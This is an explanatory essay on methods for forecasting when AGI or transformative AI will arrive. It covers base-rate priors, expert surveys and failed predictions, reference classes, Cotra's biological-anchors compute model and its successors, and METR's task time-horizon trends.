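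| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These figures are the chances of AGI by 2036, given that it had not arrived by 2020. A late start means counting from about 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. The central and high figures for computing power already give half their weight to a late start.

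Davidson combines the three versions, includes a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and gives less weight to any version that had made AGI by 2020 look likely. His overall estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%. If AGI has still not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 falls to 4.6%.

Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He admits that his judgements would hardly change if this target were slightly easier or harder, so his method is poorly suited to estimating separate dates for AGI and superintelligence.

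In an online discussion of the model, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a commenter called it "useless" because research has no clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability attached. Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might require. He also tried a more realistic model in which AGI needs many independent achievements, so that success in the 1950s was practically impossible. Requiring a hundred achievements instead of one raised the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 6.9%, when the chance of success in the first hundred years was kept the same. The commenter is still right that somebody has to choose the starting probability, and Davidson agrees that it affects the answer more than anything else.

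### How far in twenty years?

In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher until 1993, returned to a conference in his old field and asked people with twenty years' experience how far their area had come towards human-level ability in that time. He writes in *AI Progress Estimate* that they roughly agreed with his own guess of 5 to 10%, and that none of them had noticed progress speeding up. He kept asking experts he met until 2017.

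At a constant pace, a field that covered 10% of the distance in twenty years would take 200 years to cover all of it, and one that covered 5% would take 400. Twenty years had already passed, so 180 to 380 remained. Hanson concluded only that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. The table shows most of the later answers, with the remaining years calculated the same way.

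| Field | Who, and when asked | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 | None |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 | None |
| Natural language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 | Not given |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Not given |
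| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Faster |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | 180 | Slower |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | 380 | Faster for 2–3 years |
| Natural language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 | Faster for 5 years |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 380 | Faster for 5 years |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 | Not given |

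The sample is small and informal. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts it at about 15 experts, whom Hanson found at conferences and private events. To avoid one source of bias, he asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because a field defined afterwards around whatever worked will always seem to have made great progress.

A more serious problem is that the percentages have no defined scale. Boi Faltings told Hanson that computers had passed human ability at constraint satisfaction (finding a solution that meets a set of conditions) twenty years earlier. Henry Kautz said they had been at human level twenty years earlier and had since passed it. Rossi, an expert on what seems to be much the same subject, said the field had come 10% of the way to human level. Peter Norvig told Hanson that machine translation had gone from unusable to usable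 in twenty years. Someone could call that a fifth or four-fifths of the distance to a human translator, and no measurement would show which figure was right.

If progress continued at a constant pace, Cardie's estimate of 20% would put human-level language ability in 2093, and Kautz's 10% would put it in 2196. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing, by the standard of a well-educated adult. That standard may be easier than the one Cardie and Kautz had in mind, but it's hard to believe that human-level language ability is still 70 to 170 years away.

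The estimate also leaves out faster growth in money, researchers and computing power. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, but its pace doubles every twenty years. It then needs about 68 more years instead of 380, or about 39 if the pace doubles every ten years.

Hanson can partly answer this, because the field's resources had also been growing before 2012, and most of his early respondents noticed no acceleration. Davidson cites similar evidence from other sciences, where the number of researchers has grown exponentially while progress has stayed roughly steady, so more resources may be needed just to maintain the same pace. But between July 2015 and July 2016, three experts in a row told Hanson that their fields had recently sped up. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), last updated in 2020, still reports that only one respondent saw acceleration, so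 it omits the best evidence against a constant pace.

AI Impacts points out that the calculation assumes human-level AI arrives when the typical subfield reaches human level. A few subfields might be enough, or AGI might need one that doesn't exist yet. If AI that does AI research would set off rapid progress elsewhere, slow progress in robotic grasping is weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

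Hanson's own forecast was earlier than his survey implies. In TheBlaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans*, he wrote that AGI "probably won't be here until 2150". He recalled leaving graduate school in 1983 because impressive demonstrations had convinced him that machines would soon out-think people. He later learned that such demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950.

### Predictions that failed

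Hanson was in good company. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a large collection of predictions to see whether experts keep placing human-level AI fifteen to twenty-five years ahead. They found that more than a third of the dated predictions fell in that range, whenever their authors had made them. (AI Impacts later wrote about an error in their paper, so its details need some care.)

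Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, found that early researchers were less uniformly optimistic than their reputation suggests. The hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and people often exaggerate the best-known predictions from that period. In a 1973 survey of British and American computer scientists, almost all respondents expected human-level computing to take at least twenty years, and many expected fifty or more. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

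The collected predictions also come from a narrow range of people. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The forecasts are therefore a poor sample of expert opinion.

He did see signs that the typical predicted date had been getting later by about a year every year. He thought this was because people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say ten to fifty years, since less than ten seems too soon when nobody can see a path and more than fifty seems overconfident. If he is right, people who predicted twenty years often had no idea when the technology would arrive.

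Failed predictions are weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive than they seem, because every prediction whose deadline has passed would be wrong whether AGI were two years away or two hundred. Simon's mistake is a good reason to distrust a researcher's confidence, but not to replace an early date with a late one, since the people who predicted in 1973 that AGI was fifty years away were wrong too.

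The pattern has also changed since Muehlhauser wrote. In AI Impacts' surveys, the predicted date for machines that can do every task has moved earlier since 2016 instead of receding. Forethought reproduces a chart showing that the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about fifty years until AGI to about five, within five years. Still, the latest survey's date of 2042 was eighteen years away when researchers gave it, well inside the range that Armstrong and Sotala identified.

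### Which cases are similar?

Every outside view depends on its reference class, and AGI belongs to many. Davidson lists eleven successful research efforts, in fields from physics to medicine, that took a median of 75 years. Adding 75 years to 1956 gives 2031. When Davidson also allows for research goals that nobody has reached, his conservative estimate is a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years. Including those unreached goals moves the date by centuries.

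His reviewers suggested other reference classes. One was ancient ambitions, such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Another was the time between an invention's conception and a working version, as with computers from Babbage to Turing. Classes based on how slowly past technologies spread would give estimates of when AI will be used rather than when it will be invented.

A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposed a reference class of everyone who ever asks when AI will arrive. If the number of such people grows exponentially until AI arrives, about half of them live during the last doubling period, so a typical asker should expect AI within one doubling period. If their number grew as fast as the number of AI papers, it would double about every six and a half years. The median wait would then be six or seven years, compared with 71 under Laplace's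 rule, which counts years instead of people. This estimate depends on the growth continuing until AI arrives, and anyone who used the same argument during an earlier boom would have been wrong.

The history of the world economy also allows early dates. Economic growth has sped up enormously twice, first with farming and then with industry, each time beginning a new *growth mode*. Very roughly, modern humans lived by foraging for 300,000 years and then mainly by farming for 10,000, a thirtieth as long. If the industrial mode lasts a thirtieth as long as farming did, it will end after about 330 years, around 2100. On this view, a transformation as large as the one AGI might bring would be nearly due.

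That date is unreliable because it depends on when we start the foraging period. If we start it with the first humans of any species, more than two million years ago, the farming period was less than a two-hundredth as long, and an industrial period shorter by the same ratio would have ended in the early nineteenth century. Two past changes are too few to establish a timetable. Economists' more careful models have a similar weakness. Davidson notes that many models fitted to the very long history of world output predict much faster growth this century, while income per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably steady rate for 150 years.

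A reference class is most useful when its members resemble AGI in whatever determines how long the work takes. Research goals seem better than growth modes in this respect, because someone has to build AGI. But they are a better guide only when we know nothing else about the project. Growth modes are mainly useful for answering the claim that nothing so large could happen this century, since changes of that size have happened before.

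### What recent progress should change

Davidson meant his estimate as a starting point. It is what would be reasonable for someone who had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how many researchers and how much computing power the field had been using, and that AGI had not arrived. In 2021 he thought that the state of AI should lower the probability for the next few years, because machines were nowhere near running a company or conducting scientific research. Five years later, AI is solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which is a reason to raise the probability instead.

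By Bayes' rule, the updated odds of AGI by 2036 are the initial odds multiplied by how many times likelier recent progress would be if AGI were coming by then than if it weren't. Davidson's initial probability of 4.6% is equivalent to odds of about 1 to 21. If recent progress is three times likelier given AGI by 2036, the probability rises to 13%. It rises to 33% if the progress is ten times likelier, and to 59% if it is thirty times likelier.

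Hanson's experience supports a small multiplier, because if every decade produces impressive demonstrations, they would appear whether or not AGI was close. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought the AI boom at the time looked no different from earlier ones. That view is much harder to defend in 2026, because the demonstrations of the 1960s and 1980s didn't lead to general-purpose systems that earn more than $100 billion a year, or to a run of results that surprised most professional forecasters. A multiplier close to one now seems too low, but how far above one it should be depends on whether skill at mathematics and programming is good evidence that AI will acquire the remaining skills.

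Anyone who updates this way has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Two of Davidson's three versions already include the growth in researchers and computing power, so only what AI has achieved with those resources should count as new evidence. The result also depends on the starting probability. To reach 50%, someone who starts at 4.6% needs evidence that is about 21 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't, while someone who starts at 1% needs evidence that is 99 times as likely.

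## Models based on computing power

Some forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train the kind of advanced AI they have in mind, then project how much developers will have each year. They look for the year when the available computation reaches the requirement. Unlike a base rate, this method accounts for what it takes to build the AI.

Forecasters measure computing power in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The numbers are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. OpenAI used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, so a system that needs 10²⁶ FLOP would take three orders of magnitude more. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by these gains in efficiency. If a developer has twice as much computing power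 and its algorithms need only a third as many operations, its effective compute has grown sixfold.

When growth is steady, the wait is a simple division:

years = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Nearly all the disagreement is about which two numbers to put in.

### The biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made this method famous. She considered transformative AI in the form of a single model, run in many copies. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a model, so she turned to the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence. She made six estimates, which she called anchors, of how much computation it took to produce a brain.

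The *lifetime* anchor is based on the computation one brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI systems needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, had trained on about a hundred lifetimes of reading. She also gave little or no weight to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, because if those were enough, somebody would probably have built transformative AI already. This second adjustment raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

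At the other extreme, the *evolution* anchor is the total computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, each doing 10⁴ operations a second, the total over 10¹⁶ seconds is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three *neural network* anchors start from a model that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain, and ask how much practice it needs. That depends on the *horizon length*, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. One word is enough to check a prediction of the next word, but judging a business strategy may take years. The training requirement is

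operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Multiplying 10¹⁶ operations per second by 32 seconds per example and 22 trillion examples gives 7 × 10³⁰ operations, close to Cotra's median of 10³¹ for short horizons. The *genome* anchor uses the same formula with long horizons, but assumes the model needs only about as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as human DNA has bytes.

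| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a child, after a large adjustment | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples last seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Few parameters, examples lasting years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples last hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples last months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
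| Evolution | AI training is no more efficient than natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | Not estimated | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgement. She thought it about 80% likely that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, though she could see how someone might put the probability at a third. For the last row, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century, so part of her forecast's long tail comes directly from that assumption.

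Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises the three trends Cotra projected to turn computing requirements into dates. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's economic output. The model put the chance of transformative AI at 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

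In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her own median estimate for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her main reason, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, was that she no longer thought AI had to do almost everything a remote worker does. Automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon do the rest. This also made short training horizons more plausible, since code gives quick feedback. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

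### One bad input

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, reviews the forecast's accuracy. Cotra came close on the growth of spending and the fall in prices. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that Alexander says her model implied. Over six years, those rates amount to growth of 6.2 orders of magnitude instead of 3.3.

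Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that, because researchers can work directly on a benchmark but cannot yet measure progress on a transformative task. Her argument was sensible, but her adjustment was in the wrong direction. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where plenty of improvements remain, than on easy ones.

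The strange anchors distorted the forecast less. According to Alexander, using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's dates, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. The use of worms is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the forecast.

The error also shows that a forecast's apparent boldness is little help in judging it. In Epoch AI's comparison of formal models, Cotra's 47% by 2050 was far above the 8 to 25% that four others gave, even though her inputs were too cautious.

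### Letting the economy respond

Cotra fixed her trends in advance, so in her model AI progress before the target cannot change how fast computing power grows. Davidson, whose base-rate estimates put AGI much later, removed this restriction in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). In his model, companies spend more on chips and research as AI becomes more valuable, and the extra research makes chips and algorithms improve faster. AI that can do some of the research also speeds it up, a feedback loop that other models examine in much more detail.

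Davidson's median estimate is that AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, would need 10,000 times less. He thinks there is a 50% chance of crossing this gap in under three years. That would require effective compute to grow about 22-fold a year, twice as fast as it has been growing.

He has arguments for both smaller and larger gaps. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times as large needs only about ten times as much training computation. If chimpanzees can't do a fifth of our work and people can do all of it, the gap might be only one order of magnitude. The gap could also be larger. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the work that people did in 1700, mostly farming, without coming close to automating the rest. AI could similarly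 automate a fifth of today's tasks by methods that don't extend to the others.

According to Alexander, Davidson's changes moved the median date for AGI ten years earlier, to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into the same model and got 2030. By a rough calculation, growth of 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP brings effective compute to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026 and 10³⁶ in about 2033. Accelerating investment and automation can account for the three-year difference between 2033 and the model's 2030.

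Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence would follow AGI within a year unless people chose to go slower, because so many AI systems would be available to do AI research. He expects the economy to change more slowly. If people keep control of the AI, its actual use might take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to over 95%.

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, also models the whole economy. One part describes how investment increases effective compute, another how effective compute automates tasks, and a third how automation increases economic output, some of which pays for more AI. The model includes the cost of expanding factories quickly, limits on energy, and resources in fixed supply, such as land.

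*GATE* is a simulator whose forecast depends on many inputs chosen by the user, including the amount of effective compute needed for full automation. In the model, a single planner invests on everyone's behalf and, by default, knows how AI will develop. Real investors don't know whether a trillion dollars of data centres will pay off, so they may invest less than the planner would. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain, which should reduce investment and slow automation.

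Automation can increase AI investment by raising economic output, but a rise in AI's share of spending can increase it far more. If automation doubled the size of the economy and AI's share stayed the same, investment would also double, a gain of 0.3 orders of magnitude. If investors raised AI's share of the economy from 0.1% to 10%, investment would grow by two orders of magnitude. A forecast for the next decade therefore depends more on investors' expectations than on how much wealth AI has already brought them.

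### A few years or a century

Suppose that each year, computing power for the largest training runs grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute, which combines the two, then grows fifteenfold, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, a year. A forecaster who thinks superintelligence requires three orders of magnitude more effective compute would expect it in about two and a half years (3 ÷ 1.18).

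Frank accepts the same growth rate but thinks the gap is fourteen orders of magnitude. He also expects growth to slow sharply after four years. By then effective compute will have grown by 4.7 orders of magnitude, leaving 9.3 to go. Closing the rest of the gap would take another 31 years at 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, for a total of 35 years, or another 93 years at 0.1, for a total of 97.

Emma and Frank use the same formula and could agree about everything that AI companies are doing today, but Emma's date is 2029 and Frank's is 2061 or even 2123.

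Cotra's anchors produce a similar range. The next table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor's median, starting from about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026. The middle column assumes that effective compute keeps growing at the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year, while the last two assume that growth slows in 2030.

| Anchor | No slowdown | 0.3 orders a year after 2030 | 0.1 orders a year after 2030 |
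|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Already reached | Already reached | Already reached |
| Short horizon | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
| Medium horizon | 2031 | 2034 | 2042 |
| Long horizon | 2035 | 2046 | 2077 |
| Evolution | 2037 | 2056 | 2107 |

If growth in computation doesn't slow, even the evolution anchor will be reached within eleven years, so a forecaster who expects a much longer wait must expect slower growth or doubt that computation is enough. If growth slows, the choice of anchor can shift the forecast by most of a century.

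Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has already failed, because AGI has not arrived even though METR finds that AI can do tasks lasting hours. But METR tests finished models, while Cotra's horizon describes the examples used in training. A model that learned mainly from short examples may still manage long tasks, so METR's results don't rule out the anchor.

### Why growth may slow around 2030

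Developers can't keep increasing their computing power at the current rate indefinitely. According to Alexander's figures from Epoch AI, the computing power used in frontier training runs has been growing 3.6-fold a year. If prices halve every 2.5 years, the same budget buys only 1.3 times as much computation each year. The remaining factor of 2.7 has to come from spending more money or training for longer.

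If the largest training run now costs $1 billion, and spending grows 2.7-fold a year without runs getting longer, the largest run would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of the American economy, roughly $300 billion, in a little under six years. If it already costs $10 billion, that would take less than three and a half. A $300 billion run would cost about three times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as of July 2026. Companies might raise that much if they were confident of the result, and a government might go past 1%, but neither could multiply spending by 2.7 every year for long afterwards. Longer training runs would delay reaching the ceiling, but their length is limited too, because a developer that trains for years is stuck with old chips and algorithms.

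If the computing power used for training grows 3.6-fold a year and chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, training still needs about 2.6 times as much electricity each year. At that rate, if a training run draws one gigawatt today, a run in four years would draw about 44 gigawatts, nearly a tenth of average US electricity consumption. Two years later, a run would draw more than half of that consumption.

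Davidson points out that much of the recent growth in training compute came from giving AI training a larger share of the world's chips, which can happen only once. If AI already used a quarter of suitable chip production, taking the rest would quadruple its supply, equivalent to a little over a year of growth at the current rate. After that, manufacturers would have to build new factories, and their supply chains are too complex for money alone to expand them quickly.

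Developing better algorithms also takes skilled researchers, who may need years to become useful in frontier research. Doubling the number of good researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some duplicate each other's work and some steps can't start until others finish. The need for human researchers would matter much less if AI could do the research itself.

The slow rates in Frank's calculation are roughly what would remain after spending stopped rising. Cheaper chips alone add about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. Algorithms would add about the same if they improved only as fast as Cotra once expected, and a growing economy would add a little more. Frank's rate of 0.1 therefore corresponds to almost no improvement except in chip prices. His rate of 0.3 is closer to the pace that Cotra thought normal for chips and algorithms in 2020.

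A slowdown in growth makes forecasts lopsided. For example, a forecaster might think the gap is equally likely to be anything from zero to fourteen orders of magnitude. If computing power grows by 1.18 orders a year for the next four years, the system has an 8.4% chance of arriving in each of those years, or 34% in total. If growth then falls to 0.3 orders a year, the annual chance drops to 2.1% and the median wait is 12 years from today. If growth instead falls to 0.1 orders, the annual chance drops to 0.7%, the median wait is 27 years, and there is a one-in-three chance that the system will still not have arrived after fifty years.

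Cotra's 2022 forecast implies a probability of almost 4% a year that transformative AI arrives between 2036 and 2040, but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Readers of her update thought the drop was too steep. Cotra replied that her numbers might shift with more reflection, but that a short period of high probability followed by a longer one of lower probability wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the spending boom can't last unless it leads to transformative AI. One reader agreed that growth would slow at some point, but answered that nobody can be sure this will happen around 2040, and that allowing for this uncertainty would give a smoother curve.

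If 2031 arrives without transformative AI and growth in computing power has slowed, a forecaster using such a model should move the expected date later by much more than the few years that have passed. That would not mean the forecaster was wrong to take early dates seriously.

### Is a brain the right yardstick?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected the anchors. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. Moravec had made a similar comparison between computers and brains in 1988, and expected human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky also thought that researchers would find a new approach to AI that no projection of efficiency could account for, and that Cotra's dates were too late.

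Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had not made. She had asked when it would become affordable to build transformative AI by scaling up the methods of 2020, without claiming that developers would build it that way. If researchers found a better method first, the AI would arrive earlier. In a separate essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky acknowledged most of the specific weaknesses he had heard about but still found the method useful for setting limits on timelines.

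This argument defends the method well, but it gives less support to 2050 as a median. If the anchors show only when a brute-force approach would succeed, and researchers are looking for something better, the best guess should be earlier than the model's date. Yudkowsky made this point himself. Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was right that the date should be earlier but has so far been wrong about why. Progress has come mostly from more computation and steadily better algorithms, and no new approach has made the old measurements useless.

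The limit also disappears if computation alone isn't enough. Readers of Cotra's update noted that her median model needs 22 trillion examples, while one estimate put all the public text suitable for training at about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers can add video, human feedback and text written by AI, but *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) expresses doubt that artificial examples will represent the real world accurately enough. *GATE* leaves data out of its calculations too, so a shortage would make its dates too early.

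Estimates of the brain's computing power differ, which makes it hard to use as a benchmark. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁵ operations a second, while a commenter on her update used 10¹⁴. At the lower figure, training GPT-3 would already have taken more computation than a human brain performs in thirty years. The same discussion included an argument that AI could need less computation than a brain, since animals can't double their lifespans to get more experience and evolution may therefore have produced larger brains than a machine with unlimited text to learn from would need. On the other hand, people choose what to learn from and are born with useful instincts, so AI could need more.

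Errors in estimating the brain's computing power shift the forecast date more when compute grows slowly. While effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold error shifts the date by about one year. After a slowdown, the same error shifts it by three to ten years.

Another criticism of Cotra's model is that it can support almost any date. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, ran her code with his own inputs and settled on a median for AGI of 2030 or earlier. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used single values, rather than ranges, for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. With ranges, she would probably have given more weight to very early dates. Since a forecaster who already expects AGI by 2030 can find inputs that produce that date, the model is more useful for finding where forecasters disagree than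 for deciding who is right.

Later models have kept Cotra's idea of effective compute but mostly dropped her fixed trends. Crox's version of Davidson's model kept its structure but replaced guesses about growth with measurements. *GATE* still links training computation to the share of tasks that AI can do, citing Cotra and earlier work by Moravec, but has investment respond to the results. The AI Futures Project's model from December 2025 departs furthest from Cotra's biological anchors. It still projects effective compute, but uses the tasks that AI systems have already completed, rather than brains, to estimate how much is needed.

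## Extrapolating measured AI performance

Forecasters can extend a trend in what AI systems can already do instead of guessing how much computation superintelligence needs. Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to this because systems go from failing a test to nearly perfect scores within a few years, and the harder test that replaces it has a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for 2035, because nobody has yet written tests hard enough for that year's systems. METR addresses this by rating every task by how long it takes a person, which puts a ten-second task and a ten-hour task on one scale.

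### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimated times for the rest. Each AI system attempts every task six times, and software checks the results.

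METR fits a logistic curve to these results, which falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 0.8, the system succeeds on 84% of two-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 16% of 128-hour tasks. It reaches 80% success at about 2.8 hours, which is its 80% time horizon.

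A 16-hour horizon measures how hard a task the system can do, not how long it can work. AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. The system's chance of success can also be far from 50% on individual tasks at its horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, but the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of similar length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split the work.

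The first four figures in the next table come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The next three come from METR's data, as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
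|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | |

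Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, and others that are more open-ended.

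The doubling time depends on which years the fit includes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) released an enlarged task suite in January, it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. That figure may be slightly too short, because in March METR corrected an error that had raised its estimates for recent models. Its corrected fit for models since 2023 gives 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days, and Faisal reports 3.6 months for the November update. The best-supported recent doubling time is therefore about four months.

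### From two working days to a working year

A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 multiplies the horizon by 125, or almost exactly seven doublings. The wait is

years = log₂(target ÷ current horizon) × years per doubling

| Target | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
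| 200,000 hours (a hundred working years) | 3.3 years | 4.5 years | 7.9 years |

Counted from Mythos Preview in April 2026, these waits end between about the start of 2028 and early 2034. Starting from GPT-6 Astra and a 40-hour week in September 2026 barely changes the result. At four months per doubling, both starting points reach a working year in the summer of 2028.

Choosing a longer target cannot push this forecast out to a century, because a hundred years of seven-month doublings would multiply the horizon by more than 10⁵¹. The horizon would take a century to reach one working year only if each doubling took about fourteen years, some 25 times as long as the slowest doubling time in the table. Anyone who accepts the measurements but expects superintelligence in 2126 must think that the trend will not continue, or that the horizon has little to do with superintelligence.

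The second position is easier to defend than it sounds, because nobody knows which horizon would amount to superintelligence. An AI with a horizon of one working year could complete half of the year-long projects in the suite, but perhaps no better than a competent engineer would. Tasks are rated by how long they take people, so the scale excludes tasks that no human expert can finish, which are the ones superintelligence should be able to do.

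### If the trend breaks

Much of the faster growth since 2024 may have a temporary cause. In *reinforcement learning*, a system attempts many tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies scaled this up very quickly from a small base and will soon be unable to keep up that pace. For example, a company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training computation gets a fiftyfold increase, but after that reinforcement learning can grow little faster than total computation. The essay predicted that growth would slow during 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. It also mentions Ord's view that the main driver was instead letting models use more computation while they answer.

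Some early measurements fit this account. The 80% horizon was 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 54 minutes for GPT-5.4 in March. Readers of the essay thought growth in the 80% horizon was already slowing. Then Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours, and the November 2026 update gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not appeared by late 2026.

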